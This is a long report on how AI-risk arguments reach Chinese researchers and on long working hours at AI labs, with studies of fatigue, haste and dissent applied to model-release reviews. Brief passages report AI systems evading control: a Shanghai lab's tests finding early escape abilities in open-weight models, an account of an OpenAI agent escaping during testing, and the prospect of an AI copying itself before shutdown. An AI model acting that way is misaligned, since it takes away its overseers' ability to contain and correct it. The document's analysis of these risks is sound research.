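Concordia AI's newsletter had over 1,000 subscribers by April 2025, according to its own *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It is written in English to tell foreigners about China, so it probably introduces few Chinese engineers to safety ideas. The company's Shanghai forums are more likely to do that. The 2026 forum featured Bengio and included discussion of AI systems that improve themselves, according to the company's *AI Safety in China*. Concordia also runs a public platform that tests models for dangerous abilities, which gives developers a reason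 to pay attention.

The state has its own channels, including the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. Carnegie dates its launch to February 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that campaigns against building superintelligence, dates it to June in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2025 CnAISDA ran the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. President Xi Jinping gave the keynote a year later, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

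Technical standards reach engineers more directly than speeches do, because a company may have to follow them. In March 2026 a new safety working group met for the first time at TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the group's chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's later study of AI agents focuses on data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

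Accounts differ on when Chinese official documents first addressed loss of control over AI. bangkokbiznews' *จีนมองไปถึงวันที่เอไอหลุดการควบคุม เริ่มวางกฎตั้งแต่ปี 2567* (2026) dates the first measures to 2024, with more detail in 2025 and rules for agents in 2026. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) says the government explicitly added the risk in its third safety framework, from September 2026. Both could be right if the earlier versions mentioned the risk only briefly.

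The press probably has the widest reach. On 10 September 2026 the website of Guangming Daily, a state newspaper, carried a Chinese-language Global Times story about three Anthropic researchers who feared that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* translates part of the story.

| Channel | Date | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
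| Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* | 2015 | Unknown |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Five meetings, 2023 to 2026 | Invited experts |
| Chinese papers on frontier safety | April 2026 | 57 in the month |
| Concordia AI's newsletter | April 2025 | Over 1,000 subscribers, in English |
| CnAISDA's safety plenary | July 2025 | Unknown |
| Ministry of State Security's guide to an AI agent | March 2026 | Over 1 million views on one social network |
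| Global Times story on extinction | September 2026 | Unknown |

The ministry's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" had a million views, the largest known audience of any of these channels, but its message was the least relevant to extinction risk. It warned users of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, that the agent could spread misinformation. Its reach shows that safety advice can spread quickly in China, but it isn't evidence that advice about extinction does.

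Official channels also pass on the state's idea of safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political aims constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the official approach would count as unsafe in freer societies. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes the researchers who work on frontier risk as a small community with much less institutional authority than the security and industrial ministries. Lee adds that a Chinese developer's most immediate worry is usually breaking the rules on politically sensitive content.

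### People who warn and people who don't

Zeng Yi is the best evidence that a researcher can come to fear human extinction from AI without leaving China. He took both his degrees at Beijing University of Technology and now works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to MIRI, he told the UN Security Council in a briefing that AI could cause human extinction, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the extinction statement.

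Zeng was educated in China but has professional contacts abroad. In 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University launched an international research network on AI governance (Beijing Normal University, 2025). He may well have picked up some of his concern from foreign colleagues. If so, English-language networks matter, as the hypothesis assumes, but where someone studied is a poor guide to whether they belong to one.

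| Person | Training | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Beijing University of Technology | AI could cause extinction |
| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua | Doctorates from Harvard and Illinois | Calls for attention to "existential risks" |
| Xue Lan, Tsinghua | Doctorate from Carnegie Mellon | Concerned about superhuman AI, according to MIRI |
| Zhang Ya-Qin, Tsinghua | Doctorate from George Washington University | Co-founded the International Dialogues |
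| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Doctorate from Tsinghua; visits to American universities | Self-improving AI needs international cooperation to be safe |
| Xu Zhijun, Huawei | Doctorate from Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Chinese AI may be too weak to pose catastrophic risks yet |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI | Doctorate from Carnegie Mellon | Better known for his models than for warnings |

Three of the four strongest voices here trained in America, but this is weak evidence for the hypothesis. All three are senior Tsinghua professors, from a generation in which many of China's leading scientists took their doctorates abroad, so the country's prominent sceptics probably include returnees too. MIRI also had a reason to pick out Chinese scientists who agree with it.

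Their jobs may explain more than their education does. The four work mainly at universities and research institutes, while Tang, Xu and Yang help run companies that sell AI. A founder who often talked about extinction could upset customers, investors and officials. Yang's silence is therefore weak evidence of what he believes, and Moonshot did reduce the hacking abilities of its latest model, according to Thorbecke. Tang is hard to classify by education because he has been a visiting scholar at Cornell, which would make him a returnee only under a broad definition.

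### Limits on travel

Travel restrictions now reduce contact with foreign researchers, both for returnees and for researchers trained in China. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports.

The controls have since become more formal. From early 2026 some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. In September Bloomberg reported that the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the story, stresses that the requirement is not a blanket ban and that the number of families affected is unclear. According to The New Indian Express'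 *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), new rules that took effect on 15 September also let the authorities stop people from leaving if they are deemed to endanger China's industrial or technological security.

These controls apply mostly to people who already have important jobs. A returnee at DeepSeek keeps any views formed in California but may lose touch with the people who shaped them. A colleague who trained in Hangzhou may never attend a workshop in London. Both can still read the same papers, and foreign scientists can still visit Shanghai.

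American restrictions affect people earlier in their careers. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many graduate students from universities it links to the Chinese military. In May 2025 it said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields. That September it imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers.

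If fewer Chinese students spend time in America, labs will have fewer returnees to hire or avoid. The mix of people among both returnees and domestically trained researchers will also change. Someone who won a place at Berkeley in 2025 but couldn't get a visa now counts as domestically trained. If students who worry about AI risk are the keenest to go abroad, visa refusals would keep some of them in China and make researchers who never left more worried on average. Chinese exit controls could have the opposite effect. Bloomberg suggested they may push ambitious people to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving for good.

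### Knowing the argument and rejecting it

Researchers who know the arguments about AI risk may still not agree with them. For *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, Lin (2026) spoke to Chinese engineers and AI safety specialists who said they were well aware of the existential risks, but for now saw loss of control as an American problem and cared much more about catching up with American models. Lin's interviewees aren't a random sample, and "aware" could mean anything from having read a headline to following a technical argument, though the safety specialists presumably know the case for worry.

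Their main reason, that Chinese models aren't yet powerful enough, is a judgement about timing. A major state-affiliated think tank reasoned similarly. It accepted that artificial general intelligence could escape control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. People who reason this way might change their minds quickly if Chinese models caught up, even without hearing a new argument.

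Others trust the government to cope with the risks. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) says the likely response in Beijing to a rogue system would be to pull the plug, cut off the internet and arrest those responsible. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. But a capable AI might copy itself elsewhere before anyone could shut it down, and Chinese researchers are investigating this kind of danger. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai safety lab with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and found early signs of the abilities needed to escape control.

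A researcher can also worry intensely about AI risks other than human extinction. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI in September 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that the essay doesn't mention extinction and that its most prominent concerns are deepfakes and influence operations that could upset social stability. Chen is not a researcher, but lab staff hear from his ministry more often than they encounter Bostrom's ideas.

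Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, gave a more personal account in a blog post that went viral the same month. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run quickly, and expects AI to match his work within a year. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates passages in which Liu imagines superhuman AI leading either to shared abundance or to a world where a few companies control nearly everything. He keeps building it because he thinks rival companies would do so anyway. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI, and concludes that everyone should have cheap, open access to it.

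Liu evidently takes very powerful AI seriously. In the translated passages, he fears the people who will own it more than the AI, so he wants to spread the technology. Someone afraid of losing control of AI might want to restrict it instead. Liang reportedly thinks Liu's belief is what holds DeepSeek together. More exposure to Anthropic's arguments might not change Liu's mind, since Anthropic is the company he least wants in charge.

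Many Chinese researchers may distrust the people who warn them about AI risk. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for both a global slowdown and US curbs on China's AI capabilities. BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry was indignant. Kwan Yee Ng, an analyst at Concordia AI, told Lin that the proposal looked hypocritical from China because Amodei also supports the export controls that are already slowing Chinese labs. Many Chinese engineers may have first met the extinction argument as part of a rival's case for holding them back.

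The same argument is better received when it comes from a neutral source. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, a summary by Liu and Yuan (2026) for a Fudan research centre. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published a commentary that proposes using the report's three classes of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic harm) as a framework for talks with the United States. The commentary also cites accounts of an OpenAI agent that escaped during testing and was contained by engineers with the help of a Chinese open-source model. Such an incident may persuade engineers more than a book would.

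### How large the effect could be

Suppose that only people who have met the arguments worry about catastrophe, and that returnees and others are equally easy to persuade. Then the gap between two labs in the share of worried staff is

gap in share of returnees × gap in exposure × share of informed people who are persuaded.

Suppose returnees make up 60% of one hypothetical lab and 30% of another, and the arguments persuade a quarter of those who hear them. If each returnee spent one year in America, then by the earlier example 42% of returnees and 34% of everyone else have heard the arguments. The share of worried staff then differs between the two labs by 0.3 × 0.08 × 0.25, or 0.6 percentage points. In a lab of 300 people, that is about two employees, or about six if the returnees had spent all four years there. Even if every returnee knew the arguments and nobody else did, the difference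 would be only 7.5 points, or about 22 people.

The assumption about persuasion could easily be wrong. A returnee who has had lunch with Anthropic's researchers may take their warnings as sincere, while a colleague who knows the company only from the Global Times may not. If everyone at both labs has heard the arguments, but 30% of returnees and 15% of the rest accept them, the gap between the labs is 4.5 points. Avoiding returnees would then lower the level of worry at a lab because fewer staff would trust the warnings, even though all of them had heard the arguments.

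One way to check would be to compare how often returnees and domestically trained researchers of the same age, in the same kind of job, publish on loss of control. Monthly totals of safety papers can't be used for this because they don't include where the authors trained. Someone would also have to check each CV by hand, since the name-matching errors that wrongly placed DeepSeek authors at American hospitals would distort the comparison. Junior researchers often work on whatever their supervisor has funding for, so a paper on loss of control may reflect the professor's concerns rather than those of the student who did most of the work.

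## Long working hours at AI labs and what studies of tired judgment show

A researcher who accepts the arguments about AI risk still has to notice a problem at work and find time to raise it. Long hours could make both harder. They could also affect who takes the job.

### How long lab staff work

xAI has the strongest reputation for long hours, but numbers are scarce. Musk's "hardcore" ultimatum was to Twitter's staff, and xAI's adverts don't name a number of hours. In August 2025 The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software work, quoted an xAI engineer who said the team was "grinding in the office day and night". He was describing one team at one time, and an engineer who posts about such a stretch in public is probably proud of it.

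People at other American labs report equally long weeks. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal wrote that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. The story, which JL (2025) reposted as *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results*, quotes Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind, who said that work had no "natural stopping point" and that nobody was taking a holiday. A start-up executive joked about a "0-0-2" schedule, midnight to midnight with a two-hour break at the weekend.

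Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, also told the Journal that the company's concern for ethical AI fuels his work ethic, and that he and his colleagues are trying to understand models faster than the models change. Long hours are therefore not limited to speed-first labs. People who think a disaster is close, and that their own research might prevent it, also have a strong reason to work weekends.

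According to the Journal, the longest hours are concentrated in a fairly small group who improve the core models or turn new abilities into products, often after lower-paid colleagues have gone home, so these figures don't describe ordinary employees. PYMNTS's summary of the same story, *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, overstates the reporting in its headline.

People also tend to overstate their hours. *The Overestimated Workweek Revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) compared Americans' estimates of their working week with their time diaries. The estimates were typically 5 to 10% too high, and people who claimed the longest weeks overestimated the most. A researcher who reports 100 hours may well be working 85.

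Start-ups are more willing to put long hours in writing. Some have included a week of 80 hours or more in employment contracts, according to the Journal. Sonatic advertised a job that required work on site "7 days a week" and came with free housing and a dating service subscription, according to Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025). Rilla spends $1.7 million a year on housing stipends so that staff can live near its New York office and work 72-hour weeks, as Stan (2026) reported in *Rilla pays $1.7M a year in rent for 72-hour-week staff*. None of these firms trains frontier models, so these examples are better evidence of fashion in the industry than of working conditions at Anthropic or xAI.

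Takeaway orders give indirect evidence of weekend work. Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, found that corporate cards paid for far more Saturday takeaways in San Francisco in 2025 than in earlier years, with no comparable rise in other American cities. People who order lunch and dinner on a company card are probably at work. But many of Ramp's customers have nothing to do with AI, and the figure would also rise if employers started paying for the meals of people who were already coming in at weekends.

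| Workplace | Date of report | Evidence | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | August 2025 | An engineer's post | "Day and night" |
| Google's AI unit | August 2025 | Co-founder Sergey Brin's advice to staff | 60 a week |
| Biggest American labs | October 2025 | Interviews with top researchers and executives | 80 to 100 a week |
| Sonatic | October 2025 | Job advert | Seven days a week |
| Google, OpenAI, xAI and ByteDance | Spring 2026 | A Chinese press account of DeepSeek | 70 to 80 a week for engineers |
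| Rilla | July 2026 | Housing stipends | 72 a week |

### 996 and Chinese law

The 72-hour week is called *996* in China, for 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek's Secret to Success*, it emerged as China's internet companies grew in the mid-2000s and became an industry norm as competition between them intensified. Alibaba founder Jack Ma called it a "great blessing" in 2019.

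Two years later, China's top court and its labour ministry jointly declared 996 illegal, as Fortune (2025) reported. They published example cases rather than making a new law. In one, a courier company had dismissed a worker who refused to work a 996 schedule, and the authorities treated the company's rule as void. Existing law capped overtime at 36 hours a month on top of a normal 40-hour week. Someone on 996 passes that cap in the second week of the month, even if two hours of each day are unpaid meal breaks.

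The 996 schedule survived the ruling. An employer that never writes it into a contract is hard to prosecute, and an engineer who wants a promotion may stay until nine without being told to. The schedule has also spread to Silicon Valley, where some employers make it compulsory or use it to screen applicants, according to KQED's *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley*.

### Short days at DeepSeek

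DeepSeek is the best-known exception. The fullest account of its hours is in a long article about the lab that the Chinese business outlet LatePost published on 1 April 2026, according to Trivium China's *DeepSeek runs a radically different AI lab* (2026). Jiazi Guangnian relayed the article's claims that most staff leave between 6 and 7 p.m. and that Liang thinks tired people make foolish judgments that waste computing power.

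LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an unsigned English summary apparently of the same article, reports that DeepSeek doesn't record when people arrive, sets no explicit deadlines and holds no formal performance reviews. Liang believes a person can do high-quality work for at most six to eight hours a day. The company also pays for sports courses and gyms after work. LabIndex calls DeepSeek the only core AI lab in the world that doesn't overwork its staff, but nobody has measured hours at all the others.

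The leaving time in LatePost's account doesn't show how long employees work. Someone who arrives at 10 a.m. and leaves at 7 p.m., five days a week, spends 45 hours a week in the office, but someone who leaves at the same time could work far longer by arriving at 8 a.m. and working again after dinner.

Liang said much the same at his meeting with investors in May. "We generally don't work overtime," he said, as quoted by Royle (2026) in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*. Royle describes the audience as staff, but the leaked transcript begins with Liang welcoming investors. That makes the remark weaker evidence, because staff would have known at once if it was false, while investors had to take his word for it.

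His first reason was that research needs a relaxed atmosphere, because people have to think about problems out of interest. His second was that DeepSeek attempts so few things that there is less work to share out. According to the transcript on Gelonghui, he admitted that many of the company's products were unfinished and that it had chosen not to fix them. He also wanted to tackle problems in the order that would make the work easiest. DeepSeek would first get models to learn continually, then get them to improve themselves, and then turn to robots, by which time the models could do most of the work.

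An example with invented figures illustrates Liang's point about wasted computing power. Suppose an engineer chooses the settings for an experiment that will cost $1 million in chip time, and a wrong choice ruins it. If the engineer gets it wrong 10% of the time when rested and 12% when tired, fatigue costs an average of $20,000 per experiment. Three extra hours of work, even at $300 an hour, are worth only $900. But this result depends on the assumption that fatigue raises the error rate by two percentage points. For a task where a mistake costs nothing, such as drafting a document that others will check, the extra hours might be worth having.

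Short hours may also have slowed DeepSeek down. By April 2026 it had gone 16 months without releasing a newly pre-trained model, according to Trivium China. LabIndex counts five updates aimed at coding and agents from Zhipu and four from MiniMax since early 2025, and says DeepSeek released less often. A shortage of chips could explain the delay just as well. The short hours may not last, because the engineers DeepSeek now wants to hire would look after systems that sometimes fail at night.

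### From long hours to short sleep

Most experiments on tiredness deprive people of sleep, which a long working week doesn't always do. Someone on 996 has 12 hours left on each working day, enough for eight hours' sleep and four hours of everything else. A 100-hour week spread over seven days leaves less than ten hours a day. Eight hours' sleep would leave under two for meals, washing, travel and other people, so many who work such weeks probably sleep less. Nobody has published data on how much lab staff sleep.

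*Long Working Hours and Cognitive Function* (Virtanen, Singh-Manoux and colleagues, 2009) followed 2,214 middle-aged British civil servants for about five years. Those who worked more than 55 hours a week scored lower on vocabulary than those who worked 40 or less, and their reasoning declined more. The study was observational, so some other difference between the groups may explain these results. That seems more likely because overwork seems unlikely to reduce vocabulary.

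*The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) used records of munitions workers, mostly women, in Britain during the First World War. Output at 70 hours a week was little higher than at 56. Brin's "sweet spot" of 60 hours fits that pattern well, but filling shells is a poor guide to research, because fatigue can worsen a researcher's ideas without reducing the number of pages they produce.

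### What sleep loss does to judgment

*The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known experiment on prolonged short sleep. The researchers divided 48 healthy adults in a sleep laboratory into four groups. Three groups were allowed eight, six or four hours in bed each night for two weeks, and the fourth was kept awake for three nights in a row. The researchers repeatedly tested everyone's memory, mental arithmetic and speed at pressing a button when a signal appeared.

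The performance of people restricted to six hours of sleep or less a night declined steadily, and by the end of the two weeks it had fallen as far as it does after one or two nights without sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then almost levelled off, so they were largely unaware of the continuing decline. An engineer who says "I'm fine on six hours" may believe it and still be wrong.

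*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 70 articles, mostly on people who had missed one or two nights of sleep. Sleep loss had a large effect on lapses of attention, about 0.78 standard deviations, so the average tired person did worse than 78% of rested people. But those lapses were measured with button-pressing tests, a different task from judging whether a model is safe. For accuracy on reasoning problems, the effect was 0.13 standard deviations, too small to tell apart from chance.

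A newer review, *The Neurocognitive Consequences of Sleep Restriction* (Lowe, Safati and Hall, 2017), covers the sort of sleep loss that a busy job is more likely to cause. It combined 61 studies in which people slept less than usual but still slept. Overall performance fell modestly but measurably, by about 0.38 standard deviations, so the average short sleeper did worse than 65% of rested people.

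Harrison and Horne studied something closer to the kind of mistake Liang worries about. In *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making* (1999), they had people run a company in a marketing game, once after normal sleep and once without sleep. The tired players could still follow a written argument as well as when they were rested. But when conditions in the game changed, they stuck to plans that had stopped working, and their companies collapsed. The study had only ten participants, and they had been awake for at least 32 hours by the time their decisions got worse. Few lab staff stay awake that long often, though some may in the week before a release.

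If the finding holds up, a tired team could carry out a test plan well but fail to take in a surprising result that should change the plan.

Tiredness might also affect honesty. Barnes, Schaubroeck and colleagues (2011), in *Lack of Sleep and Unethical Conduct*, gave participants a chance to cheat for money. Those who cheated had slept about 22 minutes less than those who didn't. But the participants' sleep varied naturally, so something else, such as a chaotic life, might explain both the poor sleep and the cheating. A difference of 22 minutes also seems unlikely to affect anyone's honesty much.

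Barnes and colleagues argued that sleep restores self-control, which people use up during the day, but later evidence has weakened this explanation. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether self-control runs down in this way with 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories and found an effect close to zero. Sleep loss could still make people less honest in some other way, but there is now less reason to expect it.

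### Hurry and dissent

Time pressure and fatigue can occur separately, so they need separate experiments. In the most famous experiment on time pressure, *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students, one at a time, to another building to give a short talk. They told some students that they were already late, others that they were just on time, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

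| What the student had been told | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Just on time | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| Already late | 10 | 1 (10%) |

Half of the talks were about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. People usually conclude that only hurry made a difference, not thinking about kindness. If this also applies to a safety-branded lab, its staff might think about danger all day and still overlook it when they are rushed.

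The numbers are too small for that. Ten of the 19 students who were going to talk about the parable helped (53%), compared with six of the 21 who had another topic (29%). Darley and Batson said the difference was not statistically significant, but it is large, and a study with several hundred students might well have confirmed it. The result for hurry is stronger but also fragile, since one more helper among the late students would have doubled their rate.

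Hurried students may not have been callous, either. Darley and Batson noticed that some arrived looking upset, perhaps because they felt torn between the man in the doorway and the person waiting for their talk. Batson and colleagues tested this in *Failure to Help When in a Hurry* (1978) and found that people who were late seldom stopped if they thought their appointment mattered a great deal, but usually stopped if they thought it didn't. The later study is closer to a lab employee's situation, because an engineer who believes that the release will help humanity, or save the company, has a stronger reason not to stop for a problem than one who works only for the salary.

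Other research on haste and ethics has not held up. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) reported in *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)* that people lied more about the roll of a die when they had to answer quickly. In *Does Honesty Require Time?*, Van der Cruyssen, D'hondt and colleagues (2020) repeated one of the experiments twice and didn't get the same result.

Labs usually make important decisions in groups, where a deadline can change how people treat a colleague who disagrees. *Group Members' Reactions to Opinion Deviates and Conformists* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1991) studied groups of Israeli scouts who had to agree on plans for a work camp. A scout who was secretly helping the researchers argued against the majority, either early in the discussion or close to the deadline. The others judged the dissenter more harshly when the objection came late. In two further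 experiments, a noisy room had a similar effect, which suggests that people judge dissenters more harshly when they are eager for a discussion to end.

Kelly and Karau (1999) found in *Group Decision Making* that time pressure pushed groups towards whatever their members already preferred, which improved decisions when that was the better option and worsened them otherwise. Rushed meetings will therefore do more harm at a lab whose staff start by assuming that a model is safe than at one whose staff start by assuming that it isn't.

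Even without a deadline, groups are bad at using facts that only one member knows, and at first, often only one engineer knows that a safety test has failed. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of groups that could find the best answer only by pooling what each member had been told privately. These groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups in which every member had all the information.

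### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have run the best field trials of long hours, because junior doctors work extreme schedules and their mistakes leave records. Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) compared two schedules in intensive care units at a Boston hospital. First-year doctors on the traditional schedule regularly worked shifts of 24 hours or more. The researchers' alternative limited shifts to about 16 hours and shortened the working week.

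*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* reports 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one. The long shifts came with 36% more errors. The observers who followed the doctors to record mistakes almost certainly knew which schedule each doctor was on, but other doctors, who didn't know, classified each incident.

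Later and much larger trials found that relaxing limits on doctors' shift lengths made almost no difference to patients. In *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (2016), Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues randomly assigned 117 American surgical training programmes either to keep the standard limits or to drop them. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% died or had a serious complication under the flexible rules and 9.0% under the standard ones. Silber, Bellini and colleagues (2019) ran a similar trial with 63 programmes in general medicine and also found that patients' survival was no worse under flexible rules, within a margin set in advance.

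The results are less contradictory than they look. Both of the later trials kept the same cap of 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, for everyone, so they tested how to divide up a long week rather than whether it was too long. In the general medicine trial, Basner, Asch and colleagues (2019) measured the doctors' sleep and found an average of 6.85 hours a day under the flexible rules and 7.03 under the standard ones. We wouldn't expect a difference of 11 minutes to have much effect on patient deaths.

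The trials also measured different outcomes. A serious error often harms nobody because a nurse or a senior doctor catches it, so long shifts could cause many more mistakes but hardly any more deaths. A lab might be able to tolerate tired engineers if its checks are as good as a hospital's, but not if it relies on a single person to spot a dangerous result.

Landrigan later led a trial that found the opposite. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) tested shorter shifts in six children's intensive care units. Doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter shifts, compared with 79 on the longer ones. But most hospitals had not hired enough extra staff, and each doctor on the shorter schedule looked after 8.8 patients on average, up from 6.7. Once the researchers adjusted for the number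 of patients per doctor, the shorter shifts no longer came with more errors.

A lab that sent everyone home at seven without pushing back its release dates would make the same mistake. DeepSeek seems to have avoided that mistake by attempting less.

### A release decision on a Friday

Suppose a lab has promised to release a model on Friday, and the test results contain signs of a serious flaw. Three reviewers read them. Each has a 60% chance of noticing the flaw. A reviewer who notices has an 80% chance of raising it and being taken seriously, in which case the lab delays the release. If *d* is the chance of noticing, *s* the chance of being heard and *n* the number of reviewers, and they work independently, then

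chance of catching the flaw = 1 − (1 − *ds*)ⁿ.

With three rested reviewers and enough time, the chance is 86%. Long hours could lower it in three separate ways.

Tired reviewers miss more flaws. If fatigue cuts each reviewer's chance of noticing a flaw from 60% to 50%, the lab catches it 78% of the time.

A shortage of time limits what the reviewers can do without impairing their judgment. Suppose that only two of them finish reading by Friday, and that each objection has only a 50% chance of succeeding because everybody wants to ship. The lab then catches the flaw 51% of the time.

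The third effect begins long before Friday. If years of 80-hour weeks have driven out everyone with children, elderly parents or a serious interest outside work, the remaining reviewers may all overlook the same things. For example, they might all miss a way the model could harm teenagers, because none of them lives with a teenager. In the extreme case, either all three notice the flaw or none does, and the chance of catching it is *d* × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ), or 60%.

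| Invented conditions | Chance of catching the flaw |
|---|---|
| Rested reviewers, enough time, different blind spots | 86% |
| Tired reviewers only | 78% |
| Shortage of time only | 51% |
| Shared blind spots only | 60% |
| All three | 38% |

Different assumptions would change the ranking, but each problem would still need its own remedy. A weekend off would help the tired reviewers but wouldn't address shared blind spots. Moving the release to the following Friday would give the third reviewer time to finish, though everyone may be more tired by then if they work through the extra week. A rule letting any reviewer stop a release would keep a late objection from being overridden, even if the person raising it was exhausted.

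DeepSeek can't take back an open model once people have downloaded it, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it with some embarrassment. A rushed release would therefore be harder for DeepSeek to correct, which makes its lack of explicit deadlines more valuable. Liang also told the investors that he looks for consensus before he pushes a project forward. That should give doubters time to speak, unless they find it awkward to hold up a small company where everyone else agrees.

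### What applies to people who build AI

No known experiment has tested the effects of fatigue or time pressure on AI lab staff. Lab staff differ from the people in these studies in ways that could matter: they are experts at their work, many say they choose their hours, and they can use caffeine, which Van Dongen and colleagues banned. On the other hand, a sleep experiment ends after two weeks, while some AI researchers have worked long hours for years.

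The finding on lapses of attention is the most likely to carry over to AI labs, because the effect is large and many studies agree on it. It also applies to a growing part of the job, which is checking what models produce. The Journal reported that some companies appoint "captains", who take turns closely watching a model's output. Spotting a rare bad output among thousands of ordinary ones is rather like the button test. Aparna Chennapragada, a Microsoft executive, told the newspaper that AI, rather than employees, should work around the clock. If that happens, people will spend more of their time checking what it did overnight, which requires them to be alert.

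The evidence on ethics applies least well to AI labs. It comes from small or correlational studies, several related results have failed to replicate, and deciding whether to release a model has little in common with cheating for a few dollars. The findings on dissent fall in between. A deadline probably makes objections less welcome in most groups, but a lab can protect objectors with written rules, which a scout group is unlikely to have.

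A lab could test at little expense whether rest affects how well its own reviewers catch flaws. It could plant known flaws in the material they check, randomly give some reviewers a day off beforehand, and count how many flaws each group finds. It could also randomly assign different deadlines. These experiments would be much simpler than the tests Anthropic and OpenAI run on their models.

### Who can accept the hours

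Some employers intend long hours to filter applicants. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that the founder of Icon, a start-up that makes adverts, said it hires only the very best engineers "with no life". Suppose that 100 of a lab's 200 qualified candidates look after a child or a relative. If 10% of these carers and 50% of the others would accept an 80-hour week, carers would make up half of the qualified candidates but only 17% of those willing to join.

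The effect on the average view of AI risk is much less clear. Parents might worry more about the future because their children will live in it, or they might be too busy to read about the risk of extinction. Long hours could also attract people at both extremes. Batson works long days at Anthropic partly because of the company's concern for safety, and someone at a rival lab may work the same hours because he is eager for superintelligence to arrive. A lab with an 80-hour week could end up with staff who all think nothing is as important as AI but disagree profoundly about how dangerous it is.

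Shorter days don't guarantee a wider range of staff. LabIndex reports that over 70% of the 172 researchers who worked on DeepSeek's first three generations of models were under 30. Most of them probably had no children. DeepSeek had removed the long hours that keep parents out, but it still hired very few parents because it recruited new graduates.

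## What leaders and staff have said and done about risk

Elon Musk runs the lab best known for speed, but he gives some of the industry's starkest warnings. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that Musk had recently repeated an old prediction that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". On 14 September he said on a podcast that the danger of AI was "very significant at this point", according to Legum's *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (2026). His evidence was that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI were calling their own models dangerous, and he didn't mention his own lab's model, Grok.

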